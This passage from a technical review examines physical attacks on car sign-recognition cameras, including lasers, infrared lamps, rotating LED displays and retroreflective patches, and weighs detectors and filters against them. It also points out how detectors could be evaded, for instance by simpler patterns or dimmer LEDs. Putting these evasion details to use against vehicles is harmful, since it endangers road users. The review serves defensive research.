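3. **Separate the fine detail.** A Gaussian filter blurs the image by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, with the nearest ones counting most. Whatever the blur removes is fine detail, also known as high spatial frequencies.
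4. **Apply the threshold.** If more than 1% of the extracted region has high spatial frequencies, the detector flags the sign.

The last two steps amount to the following test, where $G_s$ is a Gaussian blur of width $s$, $R$ is the extracted region, $|R|$ is its number of pixels, and $t$ is the smallest difference that counts as fine detail:

$$\frac{\#\{x \in R : |I(x) - (G_s * I)(x)| > t\}}{|R|} > 0.01$$

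For example, a wide blur changes a row of pixels with values of 100, 200, 100 and 200 to roughly 150 throughout, so every pixel differs from its blurred value by about 50. The differences are zero in an evenly coloured patch.

The edges of letters also produce large differences, so the detector relies heavily on the colour mask to remove most of the harmless detail before it measures the grain. Sato and colleagues chose the 1% threshold because harmless sign images typically contain little detail this fine.

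For their automotive camera with an OnSemi sensor, they measured a different colour range for each lighting condition. In bright surroundings the range runs from a pale orange (#FFB266 in web notation) to a darker one (#CC6600). In dim surroundings it runs from light violet (#CF9FFF) to a pinkish purple (#DA70D6). The detector therefore needs the scene's brightness to choose a mask. Accepting both ranges all the time would be simpler but would let more harmless colours through.

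The paper doesn't give the width of the blur or the value of $t$, and it specifies each colour range only by its two ends, so anyone rebuilding the detector has to fill in these details. Accepting every red, green and blue value between those ends would work poorly with strong speckle. By day, the mask would require a red value of at least 204, which would discard the dark grains that make the pattern visible. The two ends of the daytime range have the same hue and differ only in brightness and saturation, so a narrow range of hues with generous limits on brightness would probably suit speckle better.

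The detector also measures differences in brightness without dividing them by the mean, whereas true speckle contrast does divide by the mean. *All Optical Speckle Contrast-Based Vibration Sensor for Photoacoustic Signal Detection* describes a similar shortcut, which subtracts low-frequency energy from high-frequency energy, and reports that it can be sensitive to background light. In a sign detector, the same pattern could therefore exceed $t$ in a bright image but not in a dark one. Dividing each difference by the local average would reduce this dependence but amplify noise in dark areas.

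The first step fails when a hiding attack leaves no box to crop, so the detector has nothing to analyse. Sato and colleagues note that successful attacks on single-stage systems are typically hiding attacks. A car could instead search the whole image for suspicious areas or keep the box from an earlier frame, but this would take more computing and probably cause more false alarms.

### What the test found

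Sato and colleagues tested the method on 300 randomly selected images from their outdoor experiments, all taken with the OnSemi camera. They divided the images into a daytime set and a night-time set, each with 75 harmless and 75 attacked images of stop signs and speed limit signs. Ambient light averaged 982 lux by day and 120 lux at night. In the driving experiments, the car approached from 12 metres away at 5 to 13 km/h.

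| Images | Attacked images flagged | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 72 of 75 (96%) | 2 of 75 (2.7%) |
| Night | 69 of 75 (92%) | 5 of 75 (6.7%) |
| Both | 141 of 150 (94%) | 7 of 150 (4.7%) |

The counts and the bottom row follow from the percentages in the paper. Its headline rates of 96% and 6.7% combine the daytime result for attacks with the night-time result for harmless images. The conference slides by Sato and colleagues give a daytime true positive rate of 98%, but the paper's figure is safer to quote because 96% is exactly 72 of 75 images, while no whole number of images out of 75 rounds to 98%.

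These are good results for such a simple method, especially since the images show real signs outdoors. But each rate is based on 75 images, so a single image changes it by 1.3 percentage points. Frames from the same drive also resemble each other, so 75 frames contain less information than 75 separate encounters with signs would.

The colour ranges came from the same series of outdoor experiments as the test images. The paper describes no separate set of images for choosing them or the 1% threshold. Settings chosen this way tend to fit the test images better than new images, so the error rates would probably be higher on another road.

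The difference between day and night amounts to three missed attacks and three false alarms, which could be chance but may also have a physical cause. Longer exposures at night average more speckle patterns while the car moves, and noisier images contain more fine detail even without an attack. But there is also less ambient light at night to dilute the speckle. Sato and colleagues don't say which of these mattered, and the results don't separate stationary from moving cameras.

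It is also unclear how much speckle contributed to the result, because the paper gives scores only for colour and fine detail combined. Fine detail could also come from the edge of the laser spot, lettering under the spot or noise. A good control would be an ordinary infrared lamp that makes a spot of the same size, colour and sharpness but without speckle. If the detector flagged those images just as often, it would be detecting infrared light rather than speckle, which could still be useful.

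### What could break it

The test covered one sensor, one laser wavelength, two types of sign and low speeds. The failures below follow from optics and from how cameras process images, and nobody appears to have measured how much they affect this detector.

A colour mask made for one sensor and wavelength may not work for another. The laser spot had a different colour on each of the four cameras that Sato and colleagues attacked. On the OnSemi camera, the blue channel rose most at all but the lowest laser powers. Zimmer and colleagues, who used an 808 nm lamp and mostly a Sony sensor, found the largest effect in the red channel. Kühr and colleagues saw magenta on the same model of Sony sensor with 860 nm LEDs. A mask that keeps only the orange that the OnSemi camera recorded by day would remove magenta pixels before the detector could check them for grain.

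Changing the laser can have the same effect as changing the camera. Sato and colleagues found that their attack also worked at 830 and 980 nm, and they suspect that shorter infrared wavelengths appear bluer in the camera's images. They also recorded outdoor attacks with a second automotive camera, but did not include those images in the detector test. Manufacturers would need to measure the laser's apparent colour at several wavelengths, on white, red and black parts of signs, and under different white balance settings, since the camera adjusts its colours to the scene.

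Speckle measurements are less reliable at greater distances because the image of the laser spot contains fewer grains. *Noise in laser speckle correlation and imaging techniques* (2010) found that the variance of speckle measurements is inversely proportional to the number of pixels. With a 6 mm lens and 3 µm pixels, a laser spot 20 cm across covers about 1,260 pixels at 10 metres and 140 at 30 metres, so the typical error would be three times as large at 30 metres.

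Simulations by González Olmos and colleagues suggest that estimates of speckle contrast are less accurate in small areas. The error was about 1% to 5% in a window of 50 by 50 pixels, depending on grain size, and 14% to 28% in a window of 5 by 5. The researchers also found that smaller grains lower the contrast but make the measurement more precise, because more grains fit in the window. Narrowing the aperture to enlarge the grains could therefore make a distant spot harder to measure.

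False alarms may also become more common with distance. A sign 75 cm wide covers roughly 150 by 150 pixels from 10 metres and 50 by 50 from 30 metres. If the 1% threshold applies to the whole crop, an alarm requires 225 high-frequency pixels at 10 metres but only 25 at 30 metres, which the edge of a single letter could supply.

Compression, noise reduction and resizing can all degrade speckle. JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and usually stores the finest detail in each block least accurately, including speckle that is one or two pixels wide. Noise reduction, which cameras tend to apply most strongly at night, has a similar effect because speckle looks much like sensor noise. Shrinking the image to fit a recognition model also averages neighbouring grains. A speckle detector should therefore receive the image before any of these steps, which may require a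 separate connection inside the car. Testing it only on saved video would give little indication of how it performs on raw images.

A dirty windscreen or poor focus can soften the edges of letters, and raindrops can distort them. Poor focus does not necessarily remove speckle, because the grain forms by interference at the sensor rather than as an image of texture on the sign. Motion blur weakens speckle by smearing the image and by averaging the speckle pattern as it changes. The highest speed in the test was 13 km/h, so the test provides little evidence about cars on main roads.

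**Saturation.** Very bright grains exceed the highest value a pixel can store. In another simulation, González Olmos and colleagues found that the error in measured contrast stayed below 2% for medium- and high-quality cameras when the average brightness was between 20% and 40% of the maximum. Above that range, the error rose quickly. For ideal speckle with an average brightness of half the maximum, about 14% of points would exceed the maximum.

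Saturation also removes the false colour. Sato and colleagues tested a version of their attack in which more than half of the pixels in the laser spot reached the maximum value. It succeeded against every two-stage classifier they tried, but they did not report their detector's performance on it. The colour mask would discard the saturated pixels, leaving only darker grains and the area around the spot to analyse.

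Scratches, peeling film and the fine structure of reflective sheeting on signs all produce detail that could pass the frequency test. They will cause false alarms mainly when their colour also matches. Rust sometimes matches by day, and low sunlight can turn the white parts of any sign orange. Temporary roadworks signs in the United States are orange with black lettering, so the mask could keep most of the background, and the edges of the letters might then exceed the 1% threshold. At night, some white LED street lamps give violet light because their coating is failing. A car may meet some of these cases every day without any attacker.

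Comparing several frames from a moving car might separate speckle from texture. Once software has aligned the images of the sign, a scratch should stay in the same place, whereas the speckle pattern should change. If the camera is stationary, comparing frames can instead separate speckle from noise, because noise changes from frame to frame and speckle does not. Sato and colleagues used this when modelling their attack, averaging ten consecutive frames from a stationary camera to reduce noise while keeping the laser pattern. Their detector, however, analyses each image separately.

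### Work since 2024

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of this detector or a larger test of speckle on road signs. Zimmer and colleagues came closest because they also had the OnSemi camera, but they lacked the detector's code. Their lamp produces no strong speckle, but their perturbations are small squares with fairly sharp edges, and a filter for fine detail may respond to edges as well as grain. Whether the detector would miss these squares therefore depends on their colour and the width of the blur.

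The speckle detector was tested on 300 images. Kühr and colleagues tested their false-colour check, which does not use speckle, on more than 180,000, although many were successive frames of the same short videos. They showed that colour alone can be a useful signature on one sensor, which makes it more important to find out what speckle adds.

Zimmer and colleagues have published 100 photographs of traffic signs, half of them with added non-laser infrared light, along with the brightness measured at each sign. These images could help with the missing control, but a fair comparison would still require photographing laser spots on similar signs with the same camera and saving the raw sensor values.

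## Detecting infrared lamps and LEDs by colour and shape

Ordinary infrared lamps and LEDs give off incoherent light, so they leave no strong speckle on a sign. But they shift the colours that an unfiltered camera records, and the attacker still has to put a pattern or a bright shape in front of the camera. To detect these traces, Zimmer and colleagues built a detector in 2026 that counts the shapes on a sign, and Kühr and colleagues built one the same year that checks the colours around very bright spots.

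### How an infrared lamp shifts a sign's colours

Infrared light raises all three colour channels, usually red the most. *WAHRSIS* (2016), which describes a sky camera modified to record near-infrared, notes that red pixels let in more of it than green or blue ones. The camera's red channel tended to saturate until its builders set a custom white balance.

Zimmer and colleagues measured the shift on traffic signs. They photographed signs with and without an infrared lamp, under ambient light of 100 to 6,000 lux, and fitted this model:

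$$IR_c = VIS_c + \rho_c\,VIS_r$$

Here $VIS_c$ is the value of channel $c$ under ambient light alone, $IR_c$ is its value with the lamp on, and $VIS_r$ is the red value under ambient light. The factor $\rho_c$ differs between channels and is largest for red. Using the red value for all three channels presumably works because a surface that reflects red light well often reflects near-infrared well too.

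As an invented example, suppose the factors are 0.3 for red, 0.1 for green and 0.2 for blue:

| Part of a stop sign | Ambient light only (red, green, blue) | With the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| White lettering | 160, 160, 160 | 208, 176, 192 |
| Red background | 150, 30, 40 | 195, 45, 70 |
| Black sticker | 20, 20, 20 | 26, 22, 24 |

The lettering turns pink, the background becomes a brighter, slightly purple red, and the sticker hardly changes. Some black inks reflect infrared strongly, and the model would be wrong for those.

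The colour shift fades in bright surroundings because the lamp's power is fixed and its light becomes a smaller share of the total. The attack also weakens. In simulations on German signs, the success rate for making a speed limit look like the lowest one fell from 96% at 10 lux to 5% at 5,000 lux. A detector based on the colour shift therefore has the weakest signal when the attack is least likely to succeed.

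Zimmer and colleagues checked the model against GTSRB-IR-100, their published set of photographs of signs with and without the lamp. It covers stop, yield, no entry, turn right and several speed limit signs from up to seven metres away. Simulated attacks using the photographed colours fooled the classifier every time, while attacks using the model's calculated colours succeeded 88% to 94% of the time. The model therefore slightly understates the effect of real infrared light.

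In the physical tests, the classifier still read the signs correctly when the infrared lamp lit them without a pattern. A detector can use the colour shift to tell that a lamp is present, but looking for the pattern targets the cause of the errors more directly.

### Counting the shapes on a sign

In this attack, small squares in the projected pattern block the infrared light. The squares keep their ordinary colour while the rest of the sign shifts, so the camera records a sign broken up into many pieces. An ordinary traffic sign has only a few large shapes. The detector of Zimmer and colleagues uses this difference:

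1. Take a single image of a sign.
2. Run Segment Anything, a general-purpose model from Meta that outlines the separate regions in an image without needing to know what they are.
3. Count the outlined regions.
4. Flag the image if the count exceeds a threshold.

The researchers did not train the model on attacks or traffic signs. They only had to choose two thresholds, one for a stationary camera and one for a moving car. Colour matters only because it creates the edges that Segment Anything finds.

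They reported an F1-score of up to 99%. This score combines the share of attacks that the detector flags with the share of its alarms that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of attacks flagged, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of attacks missed. The 99% applies only to the stationary camera.

| | Stationary camera | Moving car |
|---|---|---|
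| Harmless images | 54 | 476 |
| Attacked images | 400 | 1,158 |
| Threshold | 22 shapes | 9 shapes |
| Attacked images missed | 2.05% | 25.3% |
| Harmless images flagged | 0% | 3.4% |
| F1-score | 99% | 85% |
| F1-score from flagging every image | 94% | 83% |

The last row, which follows from the image counts, shows why the F1-score is a poor guide here. Attacked images greatly outnumber harmless ones, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score almost as well. The error rates are more informative, and show that the detector is good for a stationary camera but mediocre for a moving car, where it still catches three quarters of attacked images with few false alarms.

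The false alarm rates are less certain than they look. Finding no false alarms in only 54 harmless images is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. For the moving car, the conference slides by Zimmer and colleagues give a false alarm rate of about 0%, but the paper's accuracy on harmless images implies about 16 false alarms in 476 images.

Zimmer and colleagues also chose both thresholds on the images they then used to score the detector. They did not use GTSRB-IR-100 as a separate test set. Its infrared images have no attack pattern, so testing on them could show whether harmless infrared light causes false alarms, but not how many attacks the detector catches.

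The researchers attribute the weaker result for the moving car to distance. The car started 30 metres from the sign, where the sign is small in the image and harder to divide into regions, while the camera in the main stationary tests was four to nine metres away. The gap between the two thresholds is a practical problem because a real car passes through both ranges on every approach. With a threshold of 22 shapes, the detector would probably miss many distant attacks, and with a threshold of nine, it might flag ordinary signs seen from close up. A threshold that rises with the size of the sign in pixels might solve this, but a developer would have to set it on one group of drives and test it on another.

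The attack succeeded much less often against shape counting than against image smoothing or training on attacked images, but this comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the figure for shape counting comes from real photographs and the others come from simulated attacks at 10 lux.

The defence could also be too slow for practical use. The instructions for the published code allow 48 hours to run the full defence test on an ordinary processor, or more than a minute per image. A graphics processor would be much faster, but the paper gives no running time for the kind of computer found in a car.

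Harmless features such as stickers, patches of snow, the shadows of leaves and the lettering on direction signs can also give a sign many shapes. An attack that uses one large infrared spot adds very few shapes, so the detector would probably miss it.

Zimmer and colleagues did not test the detector against an attacker who knows how it works. The number of shapes depends on the pattern the attacker chooses, so it is not strictly a physical signature of infrared light. In their attack simulations, a simpler pattern with a twelfth as many squares reduced the success rate for making German speed limits look like the lowest one from 92% to 57%, but reduced the success rate for hiding a sign from one of the object detectors only from 100% to 98%. An informed attacker who wants to hide a sign may therefore have little reason to use a pattern that triggers the attack detector.

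### Checking the colours around a bright spot

The rotating LED display of Kühr and colleagues can show a single bright circle, which would hardly change a count of shapes. Their detector instead relies on how the sensor responds to infrared light. The centre of the circle is so bright that all three colour channels reach their maximum, so it looks white. The light gets weaker towards the edge, and on the Sony sensor they used, green drops below the maximum before red and blue do, which leaves a magenta fringe.

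The detector works in five steps:

1. Mark every pixel in which red, green and blue are all at or near the maximum of 255.
2. Group touching pixels into regions, and discard regions below a minimum size.
3. Draw a box around each remaining region, large enough to include its surroundings.
4. For each colour, count the pixels in the box that have one of the five highest values, normally 251 to 255.
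5. Flag the region if the red count and the blue count are both higher than the green count.

Suppose a box contains 400 white pixels and a fringe of 60 pixels with values of 255 for red, 215 for green and 252 for blue. The red and blue counts are each 460 and the green count is 400, so the detector flags the region. The white pixels add equally to all three counts, so only the fringe makes the counts differ. Orange light from a low sun should not trigger an alarm, because it contains less blue than green.

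This detector needs no training and far less computation than Segment Anything. But the paper does not give its values for the minimum region size, the box size or the brightness cut-off, so anyone rebuilding the detector would have to work these out from images taken with their own camera.

Across the more than 180,000 test images, the share of attacked images that the detector flagged varied widely with the sign and display:

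| Sign and display | Attacked images flagged |
|---|---|
| Stop sign, 30 cm display, day | 79% |
| Stop sign, 30 cm display, night | 99% |
| Stop sign, 30 cm display in a less effective position | 69% |
| 30 km/h sign, 30 cm display, day | 78% |
| 30 km/h sign, 30 cm display, night | 89% |
| 30 km/h sign, 20 cm display | 55% |
| 30 km/h sign, 15 cm portable display | 98% |
| 30 km/h sign, 10 cm display | 66% |

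The higher rates at night fit how the detector works. In the dark the camera gathers more light, so the LEDs produce a larger saturated area and more glare around it. In brighter surroundings the camera reduces its exposure, so some of the display may not saturate, leaving the detector no region to examine.

Display size is a less convincing explanation. Kühr and colleagues note that detection falls for smaller displays, but the 10 cm display was easier to detect than the 20 cm one, as was the 15 cm display than the 30 cm one by day. The portable display had different hardware, which may have made it look brighter. Exposure may also have affected detection, since the camera darkened the whole image to compensate for the larger displays. The paper doesn't separate these effects.

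It also does not give detection rates by distance, which would show whether the detector catches the attacks that succeed. From five metres, the 10 cm display fooled the two main classifiers in fewer than 5% of images. From 10 metres or more, a full circle on the same display fooled them every time. A detection rate of 66% would be useful if most of the misses came from five metres, but much less so if they came from farther away. A rate of 55% could also mean that the detector caught nearly every video frame at some distances and almost none at others. In that case, waiting for more frames would not help a car at the distances where the detector fails.

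The two false alarms in about 27,000 harmless images both came from the stop sign tests. This is an excellent rate, but the harmless images appear to show the same signs with the LEDs switched off, and many of them may have had no saturated region to check. The rule is not very strict, because the three counts should be almost equal around a white lamp and the detector requires no minimum difference between them. If noise alone decided their order, green would come last about a third of the time. The low false alarm rate is therefore probably due largely to the lack of other bright lights in the images. Requiring red and blue to exceed green by a set margin would reduce false alarms, but the detector would also miss some weaker attacks.

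A better test would include oncoming headlights, brake lights, shop signs and reflections of the sun. Halogen headlights are especially important to include because they emit a lot of infrared, so an unfiltered camera might record a magenta fringe around them too. The night tests used LED headlights, which emit very little infrared. Infrared lamps on security cameras resemble the attack even more closely, since they may use the same kind of LED.

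Kühr and colleagues did not test an informed attacker either. Such an attacker might try to dim the LEDs enough to avoid saturating the camera, so a follow-up test should measure whether a dimmer display still fools the classifier. Neither group reports trying its detector on the other's attack. The colour check would probably miss a lamp that tints a sign without saturating it, so a car might need both detectors to cover the two attacks.

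### An earlier attempt based on missing reflections

Wang et al. proposed a detector for infrared attacks in 2021, after using LEDs to show a Tesla Model 3 a red traffic light that people could not see. The infrared looked the same as visible magenta light to the camera. But when they shone both at a wall, the camera recorded a reflection only from the visible light. They concluded that most surfaces absorb infrared, and that a red light with no reflection on the road was therefore suspicious.

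Their detector first used a neural network to find light sources and ignored any that were not close to red. It then excluded surfaces that reflect infrared well, such as car paint, and searched the road for a reflection that matched each remaining light. If it found none, it could alert the driver.

The parts that found light sources and excluded unsuitable surfaces each had an AUC of 0.99, but the complete detector reached only 0.82. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so guessing would give 0.5. The researchers attributed the drop to other lights on the road, especially at night.

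The physical assumption does not always hold. Later attacks by Sato et al. and Zimmer et al. used infrared light that signs reflected strongly enough for a camera to record. The wall in the earlier experiment may have received too little light. The 2021 detector also excludes road signs from its search for reflections, so it offers no protection against an attacker who lights the sign itself.

### Blocking the infrared instead

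An infrared cut filter removes the need to recognise any of these traces. Kühr and colleagues used the same model of Sony sensor with and without the filter, so the filter explains why their classifiers misread every image without it and read every image correctly with it. With the filter, the classifiers' average confidence was about 93%, and the result was the same whether the display showed a full circle or two sectors.

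The paper does not report how many images this test included, but other tests should give the same result, whatever the light's pattern or the classifier, because the light never reaches the sensor.

The filter has to start blocking at a wavelength that people can still see, or an attacker could use light that passes the filter but is invisible to people. Wang et al. asked 200 people whether they could see infrared LEDs. Seven could see light beyond 780 nm, and nobody could see it beyond 900 nm. A filter that blocks nearly everything from 750 nm up, like the FLIR model described earlier, should therefore block nearly all the infrared light that most drivers can't see.

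The main argument against the infrared-cut filter is that it reduces what a camera can see at night. Moonlight, halogen lamps and many vehicle lights provide infrared, and a camera that records it can use a shorter exposure, which reduces motion blur. Wang et al. report that the front and side cameras of the Tesla Model 3 also replace the usual green pixels with clear ones to collect more light. Clear pixels have no colour filter to block infrared, so an infrared-cut filter would remove some of the light they are meant to collect. Software must calculate such a camera's green values from the other pixels, so a detector that compares red, blue and green would need new calibration.

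None of the attack papers measured how much a filter impairs a car's cameras at night. Zimmer and colleagues and Kühr and colleagues both cite earlier work for this drawback. The loss probably depends on the lighting. White LEDs emit almost no near-infrared, so a car with LED headlights on a street with LED lamps may lose little. On an unlit road with halogen headlights, it could lose much more. A manufacturer could measure this by driving the same route at night with two cameras, one with the filter and one without, and comparing the distance at which each first recognises pedestrians, lane markings and signs.

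Cost is a weaker objection. Wang et al. estimated $100 to $150 per filter and at least six cameras per car, or $600 to $900 in total. Those look like prices for filters bought individually. Phones and cheap webcams contain infrared cut filters, so the cost in mass production should be far lower.

Wang et al. also warn that adding a filter can make the camera's colours wrong. A filter normally keeps colours accurate, but software calibrated without one would need recalibrating.

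Some designs try to keep infrared vision while limiting the risk. Many security cameras put an infrared-blocking filter in front of the sensor by day and remove it at night. A car camera that did this would be open to attack at night, when the rotating LED display works best. Zimmer and colleagues describe new day-and-night sensors that have a similar weakness, because they imitate a filter in good light but remain sensitive to infrared in the dark. The researchers also tried covering signs with film that absorbs infrared, but it made the signs harder to recognise in natural light.

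Another option is a sensor with separate pixels for infrared. *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that Omnivision already sells such sensors for cars, although the extra pixels distort colours, which then need correcting. Software could subtract the infrared from the colour image before reading a sign, and raise an alarm if the infrared image contained a shape that the visible one did not.

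A car with several forward-facing cameras could make a similar comparison if only one of them had a filter. The filtered camera would read the signs, and the others would keep their night vision. If a bright circle or a pattern of squares appeared only in the unfiltered images, the car could identify it as infrared without relying on a particular shade of magenta. Neither 2026 paper tested this arrangement.

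## Using polarisation and reflectance to expose lasers and patches

An infrared cut filter does not stop attacks that use a visible laser or a patch, because both reach the camera as visible light. A laser may still be detectable from its polarisation, and a patch from the way its material reflects or emits light.

### How a polarising filter separates laser light from daylight

A polarising filter passes light that vibrates along one direction, called its transmission axis. Malus's law gives the intensity that gets through when all the incoming light vibrates in a single direction:

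$$I_{\text{out}} = I_{\text{in}}\cos^2\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the light's vibration and the filter's axis. All the light passes at 0°, half at 45° and none at 90°. Natural light vibrates equally in every direction, so half of it passes at any filter angle.

Suppose a spot on a sign sends the camera 100 units of natural light and 100 units of polarised laser light. With the filter lined up with the laser, 50 units of natural light and all 100 units of laser light get through, which makes 150. After a quarter turn, only the 50 units of natural light remain. The degree of linear polarisation is

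$$P = \frac{150-50}{150+50} = 0.5$$

For $N$ units of natural light and $L$ units of laser light, the same calculation gives $P = L/(N+L)$, the laser's share of the total light. With 1,000 units of natural light instead of 100, $P$ falls to 0.09.

A detector could raise an alarm when part of a sign has a much higher $P$ than the area around it. Measuring $P$ takes at least three filter angles, according to *PARAPH* (2016), a study of fake faces shown to face recognition systems. Two angles can miss a laser completely. If the laser in the example vibrates at 45°, filters at 0° and 90° both read 100, as if the light were unpolarised. Li and colleagues use four angles:

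$$P = \frac{\sqrt{(I_0-I_{90})^2+(I_{45}-I_{135})^2}}{\tfrac{1}{2}(I_0+I_{45}+I_{90}+I_{135})}$$

The readings at 45° and 135° are 150 and 50, so the formula gives 0.5 again, as it would for any direction of vibration.

Overexposure can hide a laser's polarisation signature. If the laser spot saturates a pixel at all four polariser angles, the readings are equal and $P$ is zero. A detector should therefore treat saturated pixels as missing data, not as unpolarised light. It also has to allow for polarised glare.

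### How Laser Shield removes the laser

With the rotating filter of Laser Shield, Zhang and colleagues search for the angle that lets in the least laser light:

1. Take an image at the starting angle.
2. Square every red, green and blue value in the image and add up the results. Zhang and colleagues call this total the RGB energy.
3. Turn the filter by a small step and repeat, until it has turned 90°.
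4. Go back to the angle with the lowest energy and pass that image to the recognition model.

The search works because the natural light stays the same at every angle, so changes in energy come mainly from the laser. Squaring the values gives bright laser pixels more weight than the dimmer background. Weighting the three colours equally helps detect blue lasers, which the usual conversion to greyscale would largely suppress because it gives blue a weight of only 11.4%.

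The 90° sweep is a flaw in the published procedure. The intensity of the transmitted laser light repeats every 180°, so a 90° sweep always includes either the brightest angle or the darkest, but not both. It misses the darkest angle for half of all starting angles, and in the worst case the best angle it finds still passes half the laser light. A 180° sweep would fix this, as would calculating the darkest angle from three or four readings.

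To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called LAPA in a dark optics laboratory. They aimed red, green and blue laser pointers from three directions at three traffic signs, which gives 27 scenes. They took one image of each scene without the filter and ten with it, at different angles. Three images of the signs without a laser bring the total to 300.

They compared Laser Shield with three ways of cleaning an image in software:

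| Method | Successful attacks corrected | Correct answers preserved | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use fewer colour levels | 33.3% | 88.9% | 0.66 ms |
| Replace random pixels with nearby ones | 44.4% | 88.9% | 8.1 ms |
| Repaint the laser area with a diffusion model | 88.9% | 83.4% | 3,500 ms |
| Laser Shield | 100% | 100% | 0.35 ms |

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images, and here it fills in what the laser covered. The second column is for scenes where the laser fooled the classifier, and the third is for scenes where it did not.

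The 100% figure comes from few cases. The paper describes the scenes as split roughly evenly between successful and unsuccessful attacks, but the percentages fit nine successful attacks and 18 unsuccessful ones. If so, Laser Shield corrected all nine successful attacks and the diffusion model corrected eight. Nine successes in nine attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%.

The task was also easier than reading a sign. The model was ResNet50, a general-purpose image classifier, and the label "street sign" counted as correct for any sign. The test therefore shows that the filter helped the model recognise street signs, but not that a car could tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign.

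The filter does not have to be exactly at the best angle. Across the successful attacks in LAPA, 60% of the images taken through the filter were recognised correctly. In the two scenes the paper shows in detail, the filter worked at seven of ten angles for a yellow crosswalk sign and at four of ten for a red no-passing sign.

Zhang and colleagues also tested three scenes on a road. Lasers made the classifier label a stop sign "analog clock", a cycle lane sign "balloon" and a white car "spotlight". With the filter, the classifier labelled both signs "street sign" and the car "minivan". The results are encouraging, but the team had not yet installed the filter and its motor on a vehicle.

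### When the laser light loses its polarisation

Laser Shield depends on lasers being linearly polarised, which is a reasonable assumption for common laser pointers. Edmund Optics' *Are laser diodes polarized* reports that a typical 5 milliwatt diode emits 400 or 500 times as much light vibrating in its main direction as in the perpendicular direction. But Edmund Optics' *Why does the polarization of a laser matter* notes that some lasers, such as fibre lasers, are unpolarised. Light can also be circularly polarised, meaning its direction of vibration rotates as it travels. A linear filter passes half of this light at every angle, as it does with daylight.

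Even a perfectly polarised beam can lose its polarisation when it reflects off the sign. *Quinn Comprehensive Exam* (2024) explains that each tiny part of a rough surface may return fully polarised light, but with a different direction of vibration from its neighbours, and a pixel adds them together. Shu, Lai and colleagues (2009), in *Describing the depolarization characteristic of rough surface by M11/M00 of Mueller matrix*, found that rougher surfaces preserved less polarisation. Measurements in *Depolarization of diffusely reflecting man-made objects* show that the loss is smallest in mirror-like reflection and grows as the angles of incidence and scatter increase.

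The loss of polarisation also depends on colour. Ilonczai reports that painted surfaces depolarise light strongly when they absorb little of it and very weakly when they absorb much of it. A red laser on the red part of a stop sign should therefore reflect strongly but lose most of its polarisation, while a green laser on the same paint should reflect less light but keep more of its polarisation.

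If a share $p$ of the laser's polarisation survives, the degree of linear polarisation becomes

$$P = \frac{pL}{N+L}$$

If only 30% of the laser's polarisation survives in the original mixture of 100 units each of laser and natural light, $P$ falls from 0.5 to 0.15. An alarm might still detect this if $P$ is close to zero across the rest of the sign. Removing the laser works much less well. At its best angle, the filter passes 35 units of laser light and 50 units of natural light, so the laser is still 70% as bright as the natural light, compared with 100% without the filter.

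In LAPA, the laser beams disappeared completely at the best angle, so most of their light reached the camera with its polarisation intact. The paper does not report how much of that light came from the sign's surface and how much from air and dust along the beam. Polarisation filtering could be much less effective against a spot on a matte sign. It could also be much less effective against an infrared laser, because many polarising films made for visible light stop working in the near-infrared.

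Daylight dilutes the laser and adds polarised glare. Because Laser Shield minimises the energy of the whole image, a bright reflection from a wet road could determine where the filter stops, even if the laser light on the sign is polarised in another direction.

Turning the filter takes time as well. The 0.35 milliseconds in the table covers only the energy calculation. Capturing ten images at 30 per second takes a third of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 metres. A passing headlight that enters the picture during the sweep may change the energy more than the laser does.

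A polarisation camera avoids the moving parts. Li and colleagues used one whose sensor has tiny filters at four angles over its pixels, so it takes all four readings at once. This lowers the resolution, because a full colour measurement needs a block of 16 pixels. A sign 50 pixels wide would give only about 12 by 12 such measurements.

### Projecting false polarisation

Polarisation cameras are vulnerable to attacks designed for them. At the CVPR computer vision conference in 2024, Li and colleagues presented an adapted projector whose light looks plain white to people and ordinary cameras but produces a pattern in a polarisation camera's image.

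They tested the projector on a model that uses colour and polarisation to find glass in a picture. They scored the model by intersection over union, which is the area that both the model and the correct answer mark as glass, divided by the area that either marks. Across 11 scenes, the score fell from 0.715 under unpolarised light to between 0.36 and 0.42 under the most carefully designed patterns. Even random patterns lowered it to between 0.45 and 0.51.

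False polarisation could make an attack detector raise alarms on harmless signs, or it could cancel the trace of a real laser. If a second source adds 100 units of light vibrating at right angles to the 100 units from a laser, the total is the same at every filter angle and $P$ is zero. Li and colleagues did not test either effect, and cancelling would be difficult in practice because the two sources would have to match in brightness across the whole spot.

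The test conditions also favoured the attacker, who placed the projector beside the camera indoors and designed the patterns with full knowledge of the model. Li and colleagues expect the attack to have a low success rate in bright surroundings. They add in the supplementary material that shiny reflections keep the polarisation of the incoming light, whereas light scattered by a matte surface barely depends on it. A matte sign would therefore protect a detector from projected polarisation, but it would also weaken the laser's signature.

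### A patch that lights up in the headlights

The coloured film on top of a retroreflective patch determines how the patch looks in daylight. Glass beads or microscopic prisms under the film reflect headlight beams back towards the car.

Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Trapped by Their Own Light*, measured how much a patch's colour changes between daylight and headlights. In daylight, their strongest red material had red, green and blue values of 94, 36 and 18, close to the red of a stop sign. In a headlight beam at night, it returned so much light that the values rose to 255, 255 and 254, at or near the maximum for each channel, and the camera recorded a white rectangle on the sign.

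People found signs with retroreflective patches almost as natural as unaltered ones. In a survey with 37 valid responses, participants rated pictures of signs from 1 (natural) to 5 (unnatural). Unaltered signs averaged 1.81, signs with retroreflective patches 1.94 and 2.04, and signs with two older types of printed patch 3.69 and 4.19.

The patches also worked on production cars, unlike most of the earlier attacks that Wang, Xie and colleagues tried. A 2024 Toyota Yaris recognised an unaltered 30 km/h sign in 95% of 20 approaches and a patched one in 40%. Recognition by a 2024 Nissan e-Note fell from 90% to 25%. The cars drove at only 5 km/h, but these results make the patches a more pressing problem than many attacks with higher laboratory success rates.

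Ambient light limits the attack on some signs more than others. On a stop sign, the success rate was 100% at 530 lux, 86% at 900 lux and 42% at 1,170 lux. On a 65 mph speed limit sign, it stayed above 90% up to 4,000 lux.

### Crossed filters on the headlights and the camera

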